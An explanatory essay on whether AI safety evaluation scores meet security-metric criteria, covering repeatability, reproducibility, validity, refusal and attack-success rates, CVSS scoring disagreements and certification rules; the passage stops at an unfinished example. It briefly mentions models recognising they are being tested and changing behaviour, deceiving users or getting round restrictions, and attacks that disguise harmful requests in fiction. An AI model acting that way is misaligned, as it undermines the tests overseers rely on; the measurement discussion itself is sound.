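# Do AI Safety Evaluation Scores Meet the Criteria for a Good Security Metric?

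## What makes a security metric good, and how is an AI safety score made?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful, or could do so if asked. Testers give the system requests or tasks, decide which responses count as unsafe, and usually report the result as a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot declined. An evaluation score is that number for one system under one fixed procedure. Developers publish evaluation scores alongside new models, and government institutes produce their own. Readers take them as evidence that a system is safe enough to release, or safer than the version before it.

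People in computer security have wanted numbers like these for much longer. An organisation that guards a network wants to know how well protected it is and whether last year's spending helped, and specialists have listed the qualities a number needs before anyone should base a decision on it. Security's own numbers have met these criteria inconsistently. The criteria are still a sensible standard for AI safety scores, because both kinds of number describe how well software withstands misuse, and people use both to make decisions.

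### The criteria

The most official list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. According to its *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a meaningful metric should be objective, accurate, precise and replicable. It should also refer to a fixed point of reference or moment in time and allow comparison with earlier measurements.

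They use "metric" more narrowly than most people do. An assessment, in their terms, is any judgement against defined criteria, whether or not it produces a number. A measure is a quantifiable, objective value produced by measurement, for example that 98% of a company's authorised accounts belong to current employees. A metric is a measure or assessment result that somebody uses to track progress towards a target. *Directions in Security Metrics Research* (Jansen, 2009), an earlier NIST publication, quotes a similar distinction, in which a measurement is a view at a single moment and a metric comes from comparing two or more measurements with a baseline.

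On either account, a refusal rate of 92% for one model is only a measure. It becomes a metric when a developer compares it with a release threshold or with the previous model's rate, and readers of safety scores usually want that comparison. This makes comparability over time, the last item on NIST's list, important. It means that a difference between an earlier and a later score reflects a change in the property measured, not in how it was measured. When the test has changed, evaluators need an anchor to link the two scores, such as a model or a set of test items that they have measured under both versions.

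A fixed reference starts with the date of the measurement. Schroeder and colleagues want organisations to record this date, partly so that others can spot expired data. Evaluators of an AI system also have to record the snapshot, the fixed version of the model they tested, because a company can change the model behind a product name without changing the name.

Jansen calls a measurement method reproducible if different competent evaluators, working independently, get the same result with it. A result is repeatable if the same evaluators get it again on a second assessment. Jansen also expects a measure to be relevant and timely, since even a repeatable result is of no use if it arrives after the decision.

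Schroeder and colleagues use different terms for the same properties in their longer list of seven characteristics. Their "consistency" means that results don't depend on who does the measuring, which Jansen calls reproducibility. Their "replicability" means getting consistent results under identical conditions, which Jansen calls repeatability. A scientist who takes "replicable" to mean that an outside team has confirmed a finding will therefore misread the 2024 guide.

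Other lists partly overlap with NIST's. Savola, in *A Novel Security Metrics Taxonomy for R&D Organisations*, repeats Jelen's criteria from a 2000 workshop talk, which are that good metrics are specific, measurable, attainable, repeatable and time-dependent (SMART). In *Security Metrics* (2007), Andrew Jaquith asks for numbers that people can gather cheaply and measure consistently, without subjective criteria. Jaquith also wants a cardinal number or percentage with a unit, and enough relevance to the decision-maker's situation to prompt action. All the lists include repeatability or something close to it. SMART does not call for a second, independent evaluator, and only Jaquith makes cheapness a separate criterion. Jaquith's demand for consistency without subjectivity combines two separate properties, since an experienced assessor can apply a subjective scale consistently and an objective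 count can vary from day to day.

### Repeatability and reproducibility as variances

Repeated measurements can't be expected to agree exactly, so metrologists measure how far the results spread. The usual framework is in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the international standard ISO 5725. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator applies the same method to identical items in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and items stay the same, but the laboratories, operators and equipment differ. ISO treats these as two extremes, with results spreading least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

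Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725*, write the underlying model in one line. On its j-th trial, laboratory i gets the result

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Lᵢ + Eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the general mean, the value around which the results of all laboratories centre. Lᵢ is the laboratory effect, the amount by which laboratory i tends to land above or below that mean every time it measures. Eᵢⱼ is the residual, the error that changes from one trial to the next. The laboratory effect and the residual each average zero, and the model treats them as independent, so their variances add:

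reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

In an AI evaluation, a "laboratory" is a team of evaluators and a "trial" is one complete run of the test. Suppose that systematic differences between teams have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while re-runs by any one team have a standard deviation of 1 point. The repeatability variance is then 1 and the reproducibility variance is 9 + 1 = 10, which gives a reproducibility standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two runs on the same model will fall within about 2.8 points of each other 95% of the time when one team does both, and within about 8.8 points when different teams do them. So if two developers each test their own model and the scores differ by 5 points, the gap may come from differences between the testing teams. A reader who knows only that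 one team's re-runs agree closely could easily take it for a real difference in safety.

Averaging n runs by one team divides the repeatability variance by n but does not reduce the laboratory effect, so the average can converge on a value that no other team would get. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki estimate the repeatability variance from the scatter within each laboratory. They then estimate the between-laboratory variance by comparing the laboratories' averages and subtracting the variation that the internal scatter would produce anyway, which requires at least two laboratories.

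Whether results vary more within laboratories or between them depends on the test method and has to be determined by experiment. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, analysed tests of lung fluid from rats at five laboratories, each of which used five rats at each of four dose levels. For the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, measured on a logarithmic scale, they estimated a repeatability variance of 0.119 and a between-laboratory variance of 1.35, so differences between laboratories made up about 92% of the total. For total protein, the estimates were 0.086 and 0.025, and the laboratories' share was only about 23%. The two tests would have looked about equally dependable within any single laboratory, because their repeatability variances were similar. Only the comparison across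 laboratories showed that the lactate dehydrogenase test reproduces poorly from one laboratory to another.

The term "reproducibility variance" has two meanings, as Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki warn. In the "gauge R&R" (repeatability and reproducibility) studies that manufacturers often run, it means only the between-laboratory variance. In ISO 5725, it means the sum of the between-laboratory and repeatability variances. The total-protein results would therefore give a reproducibility variance of 0.025 under the first definition and 0.111 under the second.

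| Source of the term | Same evaluator measures again | Different evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen | repeatable | reproducible |
| Schroeder and colleagues | replicability | consistency |
| ISO | repeatability | reproducibility (the whole spread) |
| Gauge R&R studies | repeatability | reproducibility (the between-evaluator part only) |

Jansen's two terms, repeatability and reproducibility, are the easiest to apply to AI. An evaluation score is repeatable if the same evaluator, using the same protocol on the same system, gets the same score again. It is reproducible if a different competent evaluator, working independently, gets the same score for the same system. The protocol is everything the evaluator fixes in advance: the test cases, prompts, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts, judge and aggregation rule. The ISO model supplies the arithmetic, but it fits AI scores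 imperfectly. The ISO standard covers only results on a continuous scale and requires identical test items. AI scores are mostly percentages calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, and the test item is the AI system itself, which is identical only if every team tests the same snapshot.

The size of the laboratory effect depends on how much of the protocol the teams share. If a second team receives the complete protocol, including the code, its run is almost a repeat of the first team's. If it receives only a topic, such as a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks, every choice it makes contributes to L. AI evaluators are closer to the second case than chemists are. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026 with a draft guide, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

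### Validity

A score is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. A score can be repeatable and reproducible without being valid. ISO separates these properties by dividing accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average result is to the true value, and precision is how close the results are to each other, regardless of the true value.

Nobody has direct access to true values, so laboratories use an accepted reference value instead. ISO allows a value based on scientific theory, one certified by an official body, or a consensus value from joint experiments. If none of these is available, it allows the mean of a specified population of measurements. A chemist can often buy a certified sample to check a method against, but an evaluator who finds that a model helps with 8% of harmful requests usually has no certified model for checking the test, and has to justify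 the 8% in other ways.

Schroeder and colleagues give two security examples of sound numbers that mislead. A company that wants to keep its website available could count the average number of port scans per day, which are outsiders' automated searches for open entry points. The count might be accurate but relate to the wrong goal. The other example is a phishing test, in which a company sends fake scam emails to its own staff to see who falls for them. A badly designed test can show a better success rate while giving less information about whether staff would recognise a well-made scam. AI safety tests can have almost the same problem. Clumsy harmful requests are easy to refuse, so a test full of them will produce a high refusal rate even from a model that a more careful attacker could persuade to comply.

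*Best Practice* (2026), guidance for AI evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes two forms of the problem. Construct validity concerns whether an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure, and external validity concerns whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Network lists evaluation awareness, which does not arise with port scans, among the threats to external validity. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested, and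 it may change how the model behaves.

### The main kinds of score

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is the simplest safety score to explain and one of the easiest to inflate, since a model that declines everything scores 100%. A refusal rate is therefore more informative when reported with the share of harmless requests the model declines.

To measure an attack success rate, testers choose a set of harmful goals and try to get the model to serve them, for instance by disguising the request or placing it in a fictional story. The score is the share of goals for which a judge counts at least one attack as successful, so it depends heavily on the number of attempts per goal. An attack that works 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so a report of either figure should state the number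 of attempts.

Dangerous-capability scores measure how well a model performs tasks that would help someone do serious harm, whether or not it would normally agree to perform them. One example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test items) that the company Scale published in October 2026 through a partnership with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies determine the risk that models pose in chemistry. Uplift studies compare how well people carry out a task using an AI system with how well they do it using what they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. NIST opened a draft on uplift studies for public comment in November 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

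Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a model so that the test shows what it can do. A low score might mean that the model cannot do the task, but it might also mean that the model refused or misunderstood a badly written prompt, which is not reassuring. Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators adjust their prompts on the same items that they later use for the reported score, because the prompts then fit the quirks of those items. The Network therefore recommends separate sets, with a handful of items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. A benchmark of 200 items would then leave only 40 to 60 for the final score, making it roughly twice as uncertain as a score from the full set.

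The last common kind of score is the misbehaviour rate, the share of test scenarios in which a model does something its developers or users would not want, such as deceiving a user or getting round a restriction, when it could have behaved well. The Network calls these tests propensity evaluations because they measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way. A model can have a high capability score and a low misbehaviour rate, so neither number can substitute for the other.

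### From test items to a score

In an invented example, a team wants to measure a chatbot's refusal rate, meaning how often it declines to help with online crime. The Network's document is mainly about automated capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but they involve the same decisions.

The team first writes 200 harmful requests as test items. These stand in for all the requests that real criminals might type, and another team would have written a different 200. Before the test begins, the team therefore has to choose its estimand, the population quantity that the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduces a technical publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar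 questions. The same average can estimate both, but with different uncertainty. If test items have been public for some time, a developer may also have trained the model on them, and the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

The team then chooses the prompts and settings, including what instructions precede each request, whether the chatbot can use tools, and whether the company's safeguards are on. It sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It also picks a provider to run the model. Providers can serve the same underlying model with different limits on text length, or with quantisation, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less exactly. The Network warns that the resulting capabilities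 can differ materially. If the team holds these choices fixed, they don't add to the scatter between its own runs, but they contribute to the laboratory effect when another team chooses differently. The provider is a partial exception, because it may change its configuration between runs without the team noticing.

The team then sends each request five times, collecting 1,000 responses in all. The five answers to one request will often differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but the Network notes that outputs still vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. This is residual variation, the E in the ISO model. Repeated trials let the team measure it and reduce its effect by averaging.

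A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another language model, then decides which responses are refusals. A rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will always return the same verdicts on the same responses. But it will miss refusals in unusual words, and it will count an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then helps. The rule is therefore perfectly repeatable but has poor validity. A language model can take meaning into account, but its verdicts may vary between runs and can be biased. The Network advises evaluators to check such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

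The check matters because the judge's mistakes can change the score. Suppose the judge reports that the chatbot helped in 80 of 1,000 responses, but it wrongly flags 2% of real refusals and misses 10% of the responses that really did help. If x is the true number of helpful responses, solving 0.02 × (1,000 − x) + 0.9x = 80 gives about 68, so the true refusal rate in the sample is 93.2%, not 92%. Running the evaluation again would not reveal the error, because the judge would make the same kinds of mistake at the same rates.

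The same 1,000 verdicts can produce different refusal rates, depending on how the team aggregates them. Suppose the 80 responses that the judge marked as helpful fall on 50 of the 200 requests. Out of five attempts at each request, the chatbot helped once on 30 requests, twice on 10 and three times on another 10. The average over all responses gives a refusal rate of 92%. If the team takes the majority verdict on each request, the chatbot refused 190 of the 200, which is 95%. If the team counts a request as refused only when the chatbot declined all five times, the rate is 75%. The average describes how often the chatbot refuses a single attempt, while the strictest count is more relevant to a user who simply asks again.

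An average of 92% could also have come from a chatbot that always helped with 16 particular requests and never with the other 184. In that case all three rules would give 92%, and an attacker would gain nothing by asking again. NIST separates these patterns by splitting the variance in results into a between-question part, which reflects differences in performance across questions, and a within-question part, which reflects inconsistency on the same question. In its report, language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent than their answers to a logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

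The team can now attach a 95% interval to its 92%. Its width, for the original pattern of 50 requests with occasional lapses, depends on what the 200 requests represent. If they are all the team cares about, the only uncertainty comes from drawing five responses to each, and the interval is about 1.5 points either way. If they are a sample from a larger set, the choice of requests adds uncertainty, and the interval grows to about 2.2 points either way. Both intervals take the judge's verdicts as correct and the settings as given, so they leave out the judge's errors and most of what a second team would have done differently.

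## Do security metrics meet these criteria themselves?

Test results in computer security can also depend on which team does the testing. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its systems and report how far they got. Jansen says the results are sometimes not repeatable because they depend on the individual tester's knowledge, talent and experience. By Jansen's own definitions, this is mainly a problem of reproducibility, because it appears when one tester replaces another.

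Most other security measures in 2009, when Jansen was writing, also depended on personal judgement. An evaluator would use expertise and intuition to rank systems and then attach numbers to the ranks, such as 1 for low and 3 for high. These numbers contain no more information than the ranking.

Security measurement has worked better on small targets. Evaluating a cryptographic module, the component that does a product's encryption, generally takes less time and money than evaluating the whole product. Jansen attributes this to the number of possible interactions, which grows with the square of the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Scoring the parts separately and adding up the results doesn't solve the problem, because two secure systems can become insecure when connected. A chatbot with access to email and a web browser is more like the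 whole product than the module.

Jansen also concludes that no metric can measure a system's security in absolute terms. Assessments tend to look too favourable in hindsight, because people keep discovering kinds of attack that the evaluators had not imagined. Schneier, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes a more basic reason from the researcher Cormac Herley, which is that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, even though a successful break-in shows that a system is insecure. For example, a penetration test may find nothing only because the testers ran out of time or ideas.

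Patches make it impractical for evaluators to go back and correct an old assessment when a new attack appears. Each patch or update resets the baseline, because the software in use is no longer what the evaluators examined, and the change may have introduced new risks. As changes accumulate, the original baseline also becomes harder to establish. Suppose a company has a system assessed in January, patches it every month, and learns of a new type of attack in December. The January rating is now too generous even for the original system, and nobody has rated the patched version. If the company keeps quoting that rating, it gives what Jansen calls a false impression of the actual state.

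### How a vulnerability gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a good test case because it is an industry standard and researchers have checked how consistently people use it. It rates the severity of a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. Companies use the score to help decide which flaws to fix first.

In CVSS version 3.1, an evaluator answers eight multiple-choice questions, called metrics. Four cover how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. The fifth, Scope, is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. The last three cover how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim would lose.

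Each answer has a fixed numerical weight in the specification, which an organisation called FIRST maintains. When the scope is unchanged, the evaluator adds two quantities, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)]

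A changed scope brings in a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08.

The score for a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a web page, depends heavily on the evaluator's answers. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit such a flaw without an account, and it causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability. If the evaluator decides that the victim has to do something and that the scope is unchanged, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84, impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78²) ≈ 2.51, and the score is 5.4, which CVSS labels medium. For the same flaw, an evaluator who thinks the scope has changed gets 6.1, and one who also thinks the victim need not do anything gets 7.2, which is high.

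### Disagreement between evaluators

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether professionals agree on these answers. They first asked experienced users, three in a discussion and 18 in a survey, which questions caused arguments. They then chose three questions (attack vector, user interaction and Scope) and common types of vulnerability that make those questions hard to answer. In the main survey, 196 people who used CVSS at work, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, each scored four of eight cases in random order.

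Participants agreed least on Scope. On each of the five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". One participant said that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed variance to the variance of random answers. A 60–40 split on a two-way question has a variance of 0.24, and random answers have a variance of 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. The actual values ranged from 0.035 to 0.08.

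For user interaction, 76% of participants answered that an attack requires it when the victim has to click a malicious link. Only 58% gave that answer when the malicious code sits in a web page and runs whenever somebody visits, although the official examples say that visiting the page counts. About 30% of participants had never read the official documents. Participants who consulted them while scoring did better on average, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Better guidance might therefore help, though careful people may simply be more likely to consult the documents.

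Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original cases again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave a different severity label to at least one of the repeated cases. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 24 went down and 27 went up, so the evaluators had not simply become stricter. Two of the four repeated cases were weaknesses that don't allow an attack by themselves, and some participants doubted that CVSS should apply to them. But ratings of the two ordinary vulnerabilities changed about as often, 25 times out of 59. Nine months is much longer than the interval ISO intends for repeatability, but the descriptions had not changed.

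These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Wunder and colleagues picked questions they expected to cause disagreement, and their participants were answering a survey rather than scoring at work, where 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used version 2 and mostly randomly chosen vulnerabilities, gives a better idea of typical cases. Wunder and colleagues report that 38% of the ratings in that study had a different severity label from the one in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue. That is still a lot of disagreement for a scale with so few labels.

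### Published scores and newer versions

The scores that organisations publish also differ. Software companies, researchers and others can register vulnerabilities and score them, and the NVD often adds its own score. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the two sets of version 3.1 scores up to January 2025. About 61% of the roughly 44,000 cases used to look for causes of disagreement had two different scores. Some organisations are also inconsistent in their own scoring. Microsoft had 291 groups of vulnerabilities with identical descriptions, and the CVSS answers differed within 207 of them. When the vulnerabilities in a group also had to share a weakness type and affected product, 159 groups remained, and 75 of those were still inconsistent. Companies use template descriptions, and two different flaws can share one, so this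 is not a clean test of repeatability.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the NVD and six of the other organisations why scores differ. Some of the reasons were mundane, such as mistakes and descriptions that leave out important details. But in some cases both scores are right. A Linux distributor may switch on a protection by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit, so it can reasonably give the flaw a lower score than the software's original developers would. The two organisations are scoring the flaw in different settings, so the vulnerability's name alone doesn't specify what each score measures.

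A flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, shows how persistent the disagreement can be. SUSE and Red Hat rated the attack as complex, while the NVD and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, did not. Two analysts who had carried out the attack on Ubuntu then scored it for the researchers. Both said that the attacker needs high privileges, which none of the four organisations had said. The formula gives scores between 7.5 and 8.6 for these answers, all of which are labelled high, so a user who looks only at the label would not see the disagreement.

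Consistency may be improving. Before February 2025, 48% of the scoring organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight questions, compared with 16% from then until March 2026. Zhang and colleagues think longer descriptions may have helped. However, their comparison treats the NVD as agreeing when only the original organisation scored a vulnerability, so the share that differed would also fall if the NVD had scored fewer vulnerabilities.

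CVSS version 4 drops Scope as a separate question and splits attack complexity in two, but the CVSS working group still needed several meetings after the release to clarify user interaction. There is little evidence on how consistently people use the new version. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people rated threats by answering the 11 base questions of version 4 and ten more about AI. Their answers led to the same severity label as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%. That is much better than the results for version 3.1, but the raters had practised on two examples first, and CVSS was only part of the score that determined the labels. Raters can also agree on a label while giving different answers, as happened with runC.

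Fixing a flaw in a metric's formula improves its validity but makes old scores incomparable with new ones. Jansen reports that the first CVSS formula was revised because it gave the same score to vulnerabilities of clearly different severity. Organisations also switch versions at different times. Some of Wunder's participants were still using version 2 or 3.0 alongside 3.1, depending on what the customer wanted.

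CVSS has a validity problem too, though much of it comes from how people use the scores. FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, which also depends on factors such as the likely financial loss. Yet 56% of the participants in the Wunder study used it in risk assessments. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with other systems, including one that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. When the researchers sorted the scores into categories, CVSS agreed with each of the other systems no better than chance (Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.01). This doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong, since they measure different things, but a company's list of urgent repairs will depend heavily on which one it picks.

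### Verendel's challenge

CVSS scores one flaw at a time. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Vilhelm Verendel, 2009) reviews attempts to quantify the security of whole systems. Verendel sorted a large part of the research from 1981 to 2008 by how the researchers viewed security, what they tried to quantify, what they assumed and how they validated their work. They had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but Verendel found that the validity of most methods was "still strikingly unclear" and that it was uncertain which results held for systems in operation.

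Verendel called the hypothesis weak because researchers had not properly tested it, not because they had refuted it. Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that it was too broad to test. Shostack argued that nobody would claim to represent "health" correctly with numbers, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured, and a measure can help people improve something without being correct. A commenter named Russell replied that Verendel was challenging the quantification of security as a whole, not narrower measures. Another commenter, Cormac, thought the field's real failure was that researchers did not ask which experiment could prove their claims false.

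Shostack and Verendel disagree less than they first appear to, since both leave room for a narrow measure with a stated purpose. The evidence Verendel reviewed gives little support to a single number for overall security. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) accepts the doubts about quantifying security but argues that organisations need acceptable, possibly imperfect metrics because they have to make decisions and judge whether changes have helped. That need is a good reason to use an imperfect metric, but it doesn't make the metric more valid.

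### Certificates for products that change

Security certification can't prevent patches from resetting the baseline, but it has explicit rules for handling patched products. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a certificate covers only the versions and configurations that evaluators examined. In the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, for example, the certificate no longer applies once a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1.

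The developer doesn't necessarily have to start again. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the scheme's rules for changed products, the developer can write a report on what has changed and which parts of the original evidence the change affects. If the certification body agrees that the effect on assurance is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate, a process called maintenance. If the effect is major, independent evaluators have to re-evaluate the product, reusing any earlier results that still hold.

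The size of a change to a product is a poor guide to its effect on assurance, since a very small change may undermine the assurance and one that touches many parts may leave it intact. According to the rules, there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, and the effect of a bug fix is unpredictable. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, which runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme, tells developers who use maintenance repeatedly to compare the product with the originally certified version as well as the last one.

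Maintenance also doesn't cover new attacks. The CCDB rules have a separate procedure, re-assessment, for an unchanged product whose attackers have improved. Evaluators update their analysis of the product's weaknesses and repeat penetration tests where necessary. If the product no longer reaches its original level, its owner must either allow the level it did reach to be published or have the certificate archived. Maintenance generally ends after two years, though the body that issued the certificate can change the limit.

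The rules for cryptographic modules are similar. Under the US standard, FIPS 140, each certificate entry includes the module's version number and the configuration in which the laboratory tested it, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). A vendor that has changed less than 30% of the security-relevant parts can submit an update. Under the previous edition of the standard, a larger change required a new validation, according to *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance* by the testing laboratory atsec. That edition also had a fast route for patches to publicly listed vulnerabilities, in which the laboratory reran only the relevant tests and NIST waived its fee. Without such a route, a vendor might have to choose between patching its module and keeping it certified.

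If somebody finds a flaw in a certified module, the authorities can revoke the certificate, attach a warning to it or leave it unchanged. A certificate can also lose its standing when a new edition replaces the standard it was issued under. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules certified under the older edition in new systems, after which the certificates were due to move to a historical list.

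### Where security metrics do well

Automated code analysis comes closest to meeting the criteria. A program searches source code for patterns that often lead to vulnerabilities. Jansen calls the method reproducible, repeatable, relevant and timely. Two teams that run the same version of the tool with the same settings on the same code should get the same list of warnings. That list may still be a poor guide to the code's security, because these tools miss some vulnerabilities and raise many false alarms.

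The time an organisation takes to install patches also does well. It has a natural unit, days, and two people who read the same records should calculate the same average. Last year's figure is comparable with this year's if the organisation still counts the same machines and starts the clock at the same event, such as the release of the patch. But the figure measures only how promptly the organisation deals with known flaws.

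A count can be exact and still hard to interpret. Jansen gives the example of a rise in the number of viruses that a company's antivirus software detects. Attacks may have increased, the software may have improved, or another defence may have started letting more viruses through. A fall is just as ambiguous. A team can also lower its bug count by searching less thoroughly.

Security therefore sets an uneven standard for AI safety scores. Judging by security metrics, repeatability is a reasonable demand when software does the measuring, but even experienced people often disagree when the score depends on their judgement. Security offers no precedent for a number that certifies a complex system as safe in general. Certification is stricter about product changes than the metrics are. To apply a result to a new version, a developer must name both versions, describe what changed and persuade someone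 else that the old evidence still applies.

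## Is an AI safety score a quantity?

Security evaluators have often attached numbers to rankings, and AI evaluators can do the same. NIST's criteria require a measure to be quantitative and objective, which excludes such numbers. Whether an AI safety score qualifies depends on what a reader can validly do with it, such as subtract one score from another or conclude that one system is twice as safe as another.

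### Four kinds of scale

Measurement scales are usually classified into four levels, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A nominal scale only sorts things into classes, such as blood types or kinds of harmful request. An ordinal scale puts them in order without fixing the distance between them, such as the survey answers "agree" and "strongly agree". An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with money or the number of incidents.

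Schroeder and colleagues accept only interval and ratio scales as measurement. They treat nominal scales as a way of gathering data and ordinal scales as rankings. They call an assessment semi-quantitative if its numbers lose their value outside the assessment. When an assessor puts an organisation at "level 3", the 3 is a label for a set of qualities, and adding it to another organisation's 2 would be meaningless. A CVSS score is probably semi-quantitative too, since nothing in the formula makes a flaw rated 8 twice as severe as one rated 4.

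On objectivity, Schroeder and colleagues contrast measurements with qualitative ratings such as high, medium and low. Those ratings can be subjective, and they work only if everyone understands the scale the same way.

### What a percentage counts

A refusal rate easily passes the test for a measure. If a chatbot refuses 184 of 200 harmful requests, the count has a true zero, and the 92% rate stays the same wherever someone quotes it. The rate is a ratio-scale measure of how often the chatbot refused those requests, but it may not be a ratio-scale measure of safety.

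Suppose one developer cuts the share of harmful requests its model answers from 50% to 49%, and another cuts it from 2% to 1%. On a test of 200 harmful requests, each model now answers two fewer. But the second model answers half as many as before, while the first still answers 98% as many. For someone who tries random harmful requests until one works, the average number of tries rises from 50 to 100 with the second model and from 2 to 2.04 with the first.

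The two improvements are equal when measured as differences. If each model receives a million harmful requests like those in the test, each gives 10,000 fewer harmful answers than before. Whether to compare differences or ratios therefore depends on the kind of harm a reader is worried about, and can't be determined from the percentages alone. Developers who report refusals instead of failures also make the halving hard to notice, because it appears as a rise from 98% to 99%.

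A plain percentage also gives every request the same weight, so advice on shoplifting counts as much as advice on nerve gas. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) used pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative.

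Adding up severity levels can also mislead. For a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with US teenagers, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert the levels of a clinical scale, 0 to 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one chatbot fails two level-2 cases and another fails one level-3 case. Adding the raw levels gives 4 and 3, so the first chatbot looks worse. Adding the experts' weights gives 0.8 and 1, so the second looks worse. Adding the raw levels treats the steps between them as equal, but an ordinal scale only ranks them. The weights still depend on judgement, but they are explicit, so other experts can dispute them.

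Turning a test percentage into a quantity of harm requires facts about the world. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright, starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on the copyright items of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They multiply it by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The product is about $13,600 a year, which they round to the nearest order of magnitude, $10,000. This result has a unit and a true zero, and halving the failure rate would halve it if nothing else changed. But it is very rough. It would be about 90 times larger with damages at the high end of their range, $2.9 million.

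The trial benchmark shows that two models can have the same failure rate but very different estimated harm. Both gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 fell below the required standard in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A regulator might care most about the burden, but a parent choosing a chatbot would learn more from the failure rates.

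### Composite scores

Developers often want one number for a model that should refuse harmful requests and also answer harmless ones. The usual solution is a weighted average, and the weights can decide which model comes out ahead, as in this invented example:

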